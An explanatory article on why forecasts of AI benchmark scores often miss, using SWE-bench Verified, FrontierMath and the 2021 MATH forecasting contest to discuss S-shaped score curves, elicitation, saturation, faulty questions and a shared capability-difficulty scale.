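# Why forecasts of AI benchmark scores often miss when a new benchmark appears

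## What a benchmark forecast predicts, and how a later benchmark can upset it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. People who want to know how fast AI is improving often forecast the state of the art on a benchmark, meaning the best score that any eligible system will reach by a given date. A score is easy to check afterwards, and governments and companies want some warning before AI systems can do particular kinds of work. These forecasts have a mixed record, and one recurring problem is that new benchmarks appear whose difficulty nobody yet knows.

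This section uses SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, as its example. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each built from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives the report and the project's code, and must edit the code to fix the problem. The scorer then runs tests that the system has not seen. A task counts as solved only if the tests that failed before human programmers fixed the problem now pass, and the tests that passed all along still pass. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench, and the screening removed 68.3% of them, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks the company kept.

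A forecast about this benchmark predicts only that percentage, not how many of the solutions a project's maintainers would accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing solutions that AI systems wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025.

### One question and its rules

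Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey that asked people to forecast the best SWE-bench Verified score by 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) described the 421 respondents' answers. Such a forecast is resolved, or settled against the actual result, under rules fixed in advance that determine which scores count. Manifold's prediction market on the same question, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, listed the rules in full. The computation a system used on a task could not cost more than a human's wages for the same task. AI Digest could adjust or disqualify a score if the model had seen the tasks in training and gained substantially from it. A system had one attempt per task, because a working programmer cannot submit several fixes and keep whichever one the hidden tests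 accept.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues excluded this score under the one-attempt rule, because it came from the best of five attempts, and put the state of the art at 62%. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped analyse the survey, gave 71.7% as the starting point for respondents who answered after the announcement. Two people who agreed about every published result could therefore start their forecasts almost ten points apart.

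The rules did allow most other ways of helping a model, and four terms for these come up often. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, for example on longer reasoning or more attempts. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and organises its attempts. The scaffold in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, receives the output and acts again. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower data or tasks. Elicitation is getting the best performance out of a given model, by any of these means or by better prompts.

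Elicitation can change a score as much as a new model does. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller relative of SWE-bench Verified, was 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. So a forecaster has to predict how much effort people will put into elicitation as well as how capable the models will be. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives two statistical forecasts for the January 2026 score on SWE-bench Verified, 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong.

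### Why a single number is not enough

The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Whether a seven-point miss is large depends on how sure the forecasters were, which the median doesn't show. A probability distribution would show this by assigning a probability to each possible score. Many respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI found that most of those ranges included 80.9%, so respondents did better on this question than the median suggests.

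The forecasting platform Metaculus (2025) put the same question to a small group in February 2025. Its ten forecasters had a median of 94.2%, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from 90.5% to 96.9%. Another Metaculus page, with five forecasters, showed a median of 79.8% and a middle half from 74.5% to 85.4%. The result of 80.9% fell within the middle half of the five forecasters' distribution, but the ten forecasters had considered a score that low unlikely. They put 25% on scores below 90.5% and 0.4% on scores below 64.6%, so their probability for a score of 80.9% or less was between 0.4% and 25%, presumably a few per cent.

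A forecaster whose 80% ranges are well calibrated will still see about one result in five fall outside them, so one such result doesn't establish overconfidence. It takes many resolved questions to tell overconfidence from bad luck. But this result does show a fairly obvious place to look for a mistake. The ten forecasters had put most of their probability on the last ten points of the scale, where, it turns out, scores tend to rise slowly.

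Distributions can also be lopsided for good reason. Pimpale and colleagues estimated that strong elicitation would bring scores on SWE-bench Verified to 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval extends five months before March 2026 and eighteen months after it, an asymmetry that a single date would not show.

### The S-shaped path of scores

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. At first, the best models fail nearly every task, and a better model solves only a few more. Scores then climb quickly as models reach the difficulty range where most of the tasks lie. Finally, only the hardest tasks and any faulty ones are left, and the curve flattens.

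Data that Epoch AI collected for its index of model capabilities show how scores rose on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 1%, and the best model released by the end of June 2024 scored 7%. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and it scored 47%. o1 scored 73% in December, and GPT-5 scored 91% in August 2025. The top score therefore rose six points in the first fifteen months, 66 in the next six months, and 18 in the eight months after that.

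Extending a straight line from any part of this path gives a bad forecast. Someone who extended the trend in scores up to June 2024 would have expected about 13% by August 2025, while someone who extended the trend of the following six months would have expected more than 100% by the spring of 2025. Forecasts are typically too low near the bottom of the curve and too high near the top, so where a benchmark is on its curve is among the most useful things a forecaster can know. The same model can be near the bottom of one benchmark's curve and near the top of another's. GPT-4, for example, scored 1% on these problems but 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

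Benchmark scores follow an S-curve over time only because underlying capability has grown fairly steadily. Pimpale and colleagues found that the ratings users gave to leading models in head-to-head comparisons rose almost linearly with release date, and then fitted an S-curve from rating to benchmark score. Epoch AI likewise treats a score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. If capability jumps, scores rise faster too, and a forecaster who correctly predicted how scores depend on capability will still be wrong about when models reach a given score.

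Scores on SWE-bench Verified were already past the slow early part of the S-curve when the forecasts were made. Epoch AI reported that some survey respondents forecast a score near 90% because they expected fast gains on the "steep part of the s-curve". The AI Futures Project predicted 85% by mid-2025, but its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* records a best actual score of 74.5%. Both groups were right to expect an S-curve, but it flattened earlier than they predicted. Faulty tasks may explain part of the miss, though probably a small part. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks had defects, which would put the practical ceiling between 90% and 95%, still well above the 80.9% score. Scores have since kept rising, and LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* lists 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

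### Saturation, and why new benchmarks keep arriving

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The United Nations University (UNU) says that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues tried to measure this for 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error of that gap to get a ratio R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. They count a benchmark as highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or more, which means that the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5%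 of those more than five years old. The difference between these two shares was not statistically significant.

These figures need some care because the index measures how tightly the top models' scores are bunched, not how close they are to 100%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the word "stagnation" for models that bunch together well below the ceiling. FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, began with two models at 2% and three at 1%. Those five scores give an index above 0.9, in the band for very high saturation, yet within weeks o3 had scored about 24%. The index can be just as high when models are bunched at the bottom of the curve as when they are bunched at the top, although the two cases lead to opposite forecasts.

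When a benchmark saturates, researchers replace it. The Center for AI Safety explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it moved its public tracking to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, as leading models neared the limit of earlier tests. The team behind the original SWE-bench released CodeClash in November 2025 and ProgramBench in May 2026. If a forecast is made more than a year ahead, new benchmarks are likely to appear in its field before it resolves.

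### Three ways a new benchmark can matter

A new benchmark can upset a forecast in three situations, which are easy to confuse because in each one someone says the new test proved the forecasters wrong.

**The benchmark did not exist when the forecast was written.** Someone might predict how well AI will do at software engineering in two years' time, and others might later judge the prediction by a test built in the meantime. The forecaster has no scores to work from and has to guess what the tasks will be. The forecast distribution is likely to be too narrow, and the actual score can fall above or below it. When OpenAI replaced SWE-bench with SWE-bench Verified, the score of the same model with the same scaffold rose from 16% to 33.2%, because the screening had removed unfair tasks and shifted the mix towards easier ones. A forecast based on the old scores would have been far too low, while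 one that now uses SWE-bench Verified scores to predict results on SWE-Bench Pro will be too high, because its designers deliberately made it harder.

**The benchmark was only weeks or months old.** The forecaster has only a few scores, typically close to zero. A score of 2% is consistent with models mastering the benchmark soon or struggling with it for years. It may also reflect the test's design more than the models' ability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that many evaluations allow so little inference compute that a model can fail simply by running out. Forecasts are therefore likely to be too low. FrontierMath was about a month old when the AI Digest survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of 2025, made before respondents knew of o3, was out of date by the end of 2024. RE-Bench, METR's test of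 machine-learning research, was just as new.

A benchmark's age alone is a poor guide, though. A young benchmark is risky to forecast when its scores are still near the floor. SWE-bench Verified was less than four months old when the survey opened, and the median forecast for it was too high. It was drawn from SWE-bench, which was already well studied, and its best scores had passed 50%, so forecasters could see roughly where on the curve they stood.

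**The forecast was for an old benchmark, and a new one supplied evidence against it.** The forecaster knows reasonably well how hard the old benchmark is but has misjudged how fast models are improving, or by what means. Fast gains on the newer benchmark reveal the mistake before the forecast resolves. The forecast is likely to be too low because it rests on older methods. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their own forecasts might be too conservative because they had fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before o1 and made no allowance for growing inference compute.

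Their strong-elicitation forecast of 87% was about six points too high. The omission they worried about was real, but it did not decide the outcome on a benchmark where scores were already high. Evidence from a new benchmark can justify a higher forecast for an old one only if the same improvement carries over and the old benchmark's scores can still rise enough to show it.

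## Why a new benchmark can look harder than it is

The first scores on FrontierMath, which Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson introduced in *FrontierMath* (2024), were a poor guide to o3's result a few weeks later. A first score depends on both the difficulty of the benchmark and the ability of the models that have attempted it so far, so a low score doesn't show on its own how hard the benchmark is.

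### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale. Epoch AI, where several of them work, compares this to chess, in which puzzles as well as players can have ratings. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's latent difficulty, measured on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how sharply the score rises as C passes D.

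The slope depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models that can solve one can soon solve most of the others, and the score rises quickly. If they range from easy to extremely hard, the score rises slowly. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents a continuously updated index built on the same formula, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released about fourteen months apart, are 20 points apart on this index.

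Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because the method depends on overlap. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared only through other models and benchmarks that connect them. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. WinoGrande is fixed at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to anchor the scale. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

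The formula contains no dates, but the capabilities of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate barely changed when Ho and colleagues refitted the model on random subsets of the benchmarks, though it fell to 0.42 when they added the sparse data from before 2023. They also found that extending the line in September 2024 would have given a forecast that was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards.

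### What a first score of 2% leaves open

Suppose the best model scores 2% on a new benchmark and capability then rises by 0.55 units a year. Inverting the formula gives α(C − D) = ln(0.02/0.98), or about −3.89. If the slope α is 4, the benchmark's difficulty D is 0.97 units above the model's capability. A year of progress adds 4 × 0.55 = 2.2, which raises α(C − D) to −1.69 and the score to about 16%. If the slope is 8, the difficulty is only 0.49 units above the model's capability, a year of progress adds 4.4, and the score rises to about 62%.

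| Slope | Difficulty minus capability at first score | Score after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | 3% | 6% | 16% | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 0.97 | 6% | 16% | 62% | 21 months |
| 8 | 0.49 | 16% | 62% | 99% | 11 months |

All three rows start from 2%, so the first score gives no reason to prefer one of them. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how fast capability would rise could not choose between one-year scores of 16% and 62%. Uncertainty about the pace of progress makes the forecast less certain still, but has a smaller effect. Across the 95% interval for the trend, the one-year score runs from 11% to 23% with a slope of 4, and from 43% to 81% with a slope of 8. The starting score is also uncertain, because 2% on a test of 300 problems is only six correct answers, and slightly worse or better luck would have made it 1% or 3%.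 With a slope of 8, those two starting points lead to 45% and 72%.

The slopes in this example are illustrative, but real benchmarks differ by a similar factor. A rough conversion from Epoch AI's index to the scale of the original paper gives WeirdML a slope of about 2 and ARC-AGI about 5. With those slopes, a first score of 2% would rise to about 6% a year later on a benchmark like WeirdML, and to about 24% on one like ARC-AGI.

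Scores near the floor also provide little information about a model's capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds random noise to the formula and calculates how precisely a score measures capability. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine a model's capability to within about 0.75 index points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4. The curve is symmetrical, so a score of 5% should be about as uninformative as one of 95%. According to the essay, real scores vary less near 0% and 100% than its noise term assumes, so the figure of 4 is too high, but the general pattern holds.

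Results on individual tasks could in principle reveal the slope sooner. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a collection of tasks spread over a range of difficulties, and estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it and how often, using up to 32 attempts per model. The method needs models of widely varying capability, but for a new and very hard benchmark, models that are strong enough do not exist yet. If every model fails two tasks every time, nobody can tell which is harder.

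A second round of scores is more useful. In the example, slopes of 4 and 8 give scores of 6% and 16% after six months, and a test with a few hundred tasks can detect that difference. But a sudden jump in capability on a shallow benchmark looks the same as steady progress on a steep one, and only scores on other benchmarks can show which happened.

### Why first impressions tend to be too pessimistic

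According to the fitted model, the hardest benchmarks in late 2025 were still well beyond the best systems. Ho and colleagues thought it probably overestimated these difficulties because most scores on the newest benchmarks lay on the "flat part of the sigmoid", but they did not test this. Flatness alone makes a difficulty estimate imprecise, so it could be too high or too low. The estimate comes out too high if the fitted slope is too shallow. In the table, the same 2% score puts the difficulty 0.49 units above the model's capability with a slope of 8, and 1.95 units above it with a slope of 2. First scores also tend to understate what models will soon do, for several reasons unrelated to curve fitting.

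A new benchmark can look harder than it is partly because its designers choose tasks that current models fail, since a test that models already pass is of little use. This lowers the first scores. For example, a model might have a one-in-five chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate tasks. The designers run it once, discard the 200 or so tasks it solves, and publish the other 800. The model's score on those 800 is 0%, but if someone runs it on them again, it will score about 20%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the effect is usually smaller, but luck in the first run always biases the published score downward.

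Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a benchmark whose problems were selected about as strictly as possible. Bloom chose 68 problems, for their interest and difficulty, from 652 open ones on a website that tracks the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored 0%. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026. AI systems had by then solved several other Erdős problems, which were therefore ineligible. The score measures how systems do on the problems that remained after those successes, not their success rate on Erdős problems in general. Scores also may not rise quickly, because some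 of these problems may be beyond anyone for decades, and the first scores can't show how many.

First runs also tend to use little elicitation. Epoch AI initially limited models to 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per FrontierMath problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that it raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly ran out. The choice of setup can matter much more than the token limit. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported a score of over 32% for o3-mini, while the same model scored 11% with Epoch AI's scaffold. With a slope of 4, going from 11% to 32% would take about seven months of ordinary progress. Some of the gap may come from the choice of problems, since Epoch AI points out that the two organisations used different subsets.

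The difficulty of a benchmark for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models, though it is the obvious one to use when there are few scores. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that by October 2025 models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once. On SimpleBench, another of the 38 benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone data, people with no special training outscored the leading models when it came out. Part of the reason is that a problem can be hard for people because few of them know the relevant result, which is less of an obstacle for a system that was trained on much of the literature or can search it. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch AI's comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Epoch AI expected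 search to help, because some of the problems require adapting obscure knowledge.

Human judgements of difficulty are still somewhat informative. On FrontierMath, models solved a larger share of the problems in the tiers that mathematicians had rated easier. People seem to be better at ranking problems of the same kind by difficulty than at predicting how hard a whole benchmark will be for current models.

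AI companies may also start to train for a benchmark once it becomes well known, which would lift its scores faster than general capability rises. Ho and colleagues looked for this by estimating capability twice, once from benchmarks whose results the leading developers publish and once from benchmarks whose results they don't. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, which equals two to three months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences nearly as large, so this is weak evidence. The effect is probably small on average, but it could be large for a particular benchmark that companies care about.

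### Faulty questions and the ceiling

Faulty questions can cause the opposite error. They lower the highest score a model can reach, so a forecaster who expects scores to keep rising to 100% will overestimate them.

FrontierMath turned out to have far more faulty problems than the 7% its makers estimated at release. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious figure. On 12 June 2026, it published a second version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now gives the first version an error rate of 43% for the three main tiers and 40% for the hardest tier, so the index treats 57% as the highest possible score on the main tiers.

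The faulty problems made the sound ones look harder than they were, because they limited the highest achievable score to about 57%. GPT-5 scored 29% on the main tiers with the larger token limit, which is 51% of that ceiling. This puts it about level with the benchmark's difficulty, not well below it as the raw score suggests. The ceiling is only approximate, since a model can sometimes get the expected answer to a flawed question. In October 2025 Epoch AI cited its own projection that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. If the ceiling was really near 57%, no model could have reached 70% on the first version. When the corrected version came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that it showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities.

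The share of problems that at least one model had solved by October 2025 was also 57%. At the time, Epoch AI inferred that roughly 20% of the problems were beyond existing models. If the solved problems were mostly sound, very few sound problems remained unsolved, and models were much closer to finishing the benchmark than that estimate implied. Epoch AI has not published a comparison of the solved problems with the sound ones, so the match may be a coincidence.

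In the worked example, a ceiling of 57% matters much more on a steep benchmark than on a shallow one. After a first score of 2%, the ceiling lowers the forecast for one year later from 16% to 14% if the slope is 4, and from 62% to 43% if the slope is 8. A forecaster who correctly predicts the steeper slope but ignores the ceiling would therefore overestimate the score by 19 percentage points.

Faults are hard to find while a benchmark is new, because a question that every model gets wrong may be either faulty or just hard. They become easier to find when several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Researchers recently used such agreement to check MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found 63 wrong keys, about 1% of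 the total. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the cases the researchers resolved. There may be more errors outside the disputed questions, but the result suggests that FrontierMath's error rate was unusual and that forecasters should not assume a ceiling of 57% for every new test.

### One number for capability

The formula gives each model a single capability, and Ho and colleagues checked how much this simplification hurts accuracy by comparing predicted with actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40 it explained 81%. These figures are respectable, but they describe scores that had already been used to fit the formula. They are also best for the benchmarks with the most data, and a new benchmark has the least.

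The misses also follow a pattern of specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability would predict and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The same kind of specialisation was visible a year later. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Fable 5.1 led the software engineering version of the index by 167 to 164.

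Researchers don't agree on how many numbers would be enough. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one analysis that found a single general factor in the performance of language models, one that found two and one that found three. It attributes the disagreement partly to the changing set of models researchers tested.

The record score on a benchmark often comes from a model with a particular strength in the field, so a forecaster who enters the capability of the best general model into the formula will tend to predict too low a record. Three extra index points would raise a score of 50% to about 65% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but to only 56% on one as shallow as WeirdML.

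### Scores without natural units

Capability on this scale has no natural unit. Halving every capability and difficulty and doubling every slope would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability of 3 means. This doesn't matter much for forecasting a benchmark score, because the forecast depends on the slope multiplied by the yearly gain in capability (2.2 or 4.4 in the worked example), and that product is the same in any units.

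A deeper problem is that the spacing of the scale depends on the formula's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. If other shapes were allowed, one could stretch the upper part of the capability scale, bend the curves to match, and fit the scores equally well. Progress that was steady on the old scale would then accelerate on the new one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that its index is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the scores alone cannot establish this, because the equal steps come from the curve Epoch AI chose.

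The data don't clearly favour the S-curve over a straight line, either. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores held out of the fit, and the S-curve explained 86.4%. But the two shapes lead to very different forecasts for a new benchmark. If the first score is 2% and the line is as steep as the middle of an S-curve with a slope of 4, the line predicts 57% after a year, compared with 16% for the S-curve. The two shapes differ most near the floor, and the scores from well-studied benchmarks that dominate the fit provide little evidence about which shape is right there.

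One response is to tie the scale to something that has units, such as time. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates for models with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, and by their formula a capability gain of 0.55 multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. *BRIDGE* (2026) similarly ties the fitted difficulty of individual tasks, which has no meaning in human terms by itself, to the time people need to complete them.

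Human time makes the scale easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether progress is steady, because a straight line in capability is exponential growth in task length. A forecaster can estimate how a model between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would score on a well-studied benchmark without taking a view on the true spacing of the scale. But a forecast for next year requires the trend to stay straight on whichever scale the forecaster uses, and there is some evidence that it bent recently. Ho and colleagues found that the best-fitting break in the trend was in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. If a benchmark has a first score of 2% and a slope of 8, the older rate gives a score of 25% after a year and the newer one gives 83%.

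## The 2021 forecasts for the MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants had until the end of September to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four dates. One of the benchmarks was MATH, which Steinhardt had helped create and which was about five months old.

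MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. A model has to produce the exact final answer, so guessing rarely works. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the rules for which scores counted. A model could train on anything except the test problems and could write out its reasoning before answering. Scores from unreleased models counted if the company officially reported them, so forecasters had to allow for work that companies had not yet made public.

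| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The MMLU result was also in the far tail of their distribution. The video result was slightly above the forecast and the result on altered images was slightly below it, but both were within the range they had considered plausible.

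Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the questions independent, that would happen about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both depend on language models, so one unexpected advance could make both forecasts wrong. The two misses are therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than two unrelated misses would be. The result on altered images also rules out the simplest explanation, that the forecasters underestimated every kind of progress in AI.

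### What the first scores suggested

The forecasters' main evidence about MATH was the paper that introduced it, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). Hendrycks and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which scored from 3.0% to 6.9%. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, scored 5.4%, and one 15 times larger scored 6.9%. On that trend, each tenfold increase in size adds about 1.3 percentage points, so a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that large gains would require new methods.

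The choice of curve matters less here than one might expect, although a straight line is a poor choice on the flat part of the curve. An S-curve through the same two scores reaches 40% at about 10^19 parameters, some twenty million times the size of PaLM, the largest model Google used a year later. The straight line predicts about 10% for a model with PaLM's 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is loose because the GPT-2 models had extra mathematical training and PaLM did not, but the trend in model size seems to have predicted PaLM's score fairly well. The forecast of 12.7% was too low because researchers changed what the models trained on and how they answered.

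### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Minerva set the record. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built it from PaLM in three sizes and described it in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*.

| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

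The researchers first fine-tuned PaLM on technical text. They collected 38.5 billion tokens, split fairly evenly between scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation. Programs that clean web pages for training often strip out formulas, so earlier models had trained on many mathematical pages without them. The researchers kept the formulas in Minerva's data. This training added almost 25 points to the largest model's score, even though it used only 26 billion tokens, less than one pass through the data.

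Minerva also wrote out its reasoning before giving a final answer. The prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, and the model solved the new problem in the same step-by-step style. This lets a model use the result of one step in the next instead of producing the answer all at once. The table doesn't show how much the written steps helped, because plain PaLM apparently used them too.

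Finally, the researchers had the largest model solve each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer. A problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so correct solutions tend to produce the same answer while incorrect ones produce different answers. Voting added nearly 17 points. Unlike best-of-k scoring, it doesn't require knowing which answer is right, so the contest rules allowed it.

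Even the smallest Minerva model, with one attempt per problem, scored higher than the forecasters' 12.7%. It had fewer parameters than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored 5.6% after Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public language model, and it scored 19.1%. So by mid-2022 a public model could score about three times the published record, but nobody had published its score. When few people are working on a benchmark, the published record can be well below what existing models can score.

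The new score could have been misleading if the model had memorised the problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the middle-sized model answered most confidently, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data, and found no match. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy. In a separate check, about 8% of the model's correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. Neither memorisation nor faulty reasoning comes close to explaining a jump of 43 points.

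### What the forecasters could have known

Two of Minerva's methods became well known only after the contest closed. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) showed that language models do much better at long calculations when they write down the intermediate steps, but it came out late in 2021. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which first appeared in March 2022, introduced majority voting over written-out solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, voting raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4%. The contest's forecasters had neither result, though someone updating a forecast that spring could have used both.

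The evidence available to forecasters on written-out reasoning was discouraging. When Hendrycks and colleagues had GPT-2 write a full solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes led to errors in the rest of the solution, and predicted that writing out the steps might help once models became more reliable. A forecaster who considered only the scores would have concluded that the method had failed, even though the result came from a weak model.

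The evidence on mathematical training was much more encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues had built a large set of exercises with solutions, and training on it allowed a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters to match a GPT-3 model 130 times larger. Both scored just over 5%, so the benefit looked negligible in percentage points. When scores are this low, the increase in model size needed to produce the same gain is more informative than the change in score. By that measure, forecasters had good evidence in 2021 that the right training text could matter a great deal.

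The forecasters could also have noticed how little effort had gone into MATH. The published scores came from a handful of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, and no large company had reported a serious attempt. That was a reason to give more than a negligible probability to scores above 20%, though not necessarily to predict 50%. Nobody could know in September 2021 that Google would train a 540-billion-parameter model on mathematics and report the result by the following June.

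### Excuses for the first-year miss

Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved, apparently by coincidence. If Google had published it a day later, the question would have resolved at 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. The size of the first-year error therefore depended a lot on luck. But the forecasters had also predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so Minerva had already passed the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 and nearly matched the one for 2025. The coincidence doesn't explain the error on MMLU either. DeepMind's Gopher model passed the June 2022 forecast in December 2021, and another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, set the final score of 67.5% in March 2022.

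Hypermind's interface may also have made some distributions too narrow, because it limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU, and later estimated a 40% chance that his range would have included the MMLU result if there had been no limit. His MATH forecast had not reached the limit. He said he would probably have put more weight on high MATH scores if the interface had let him combine several curves, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

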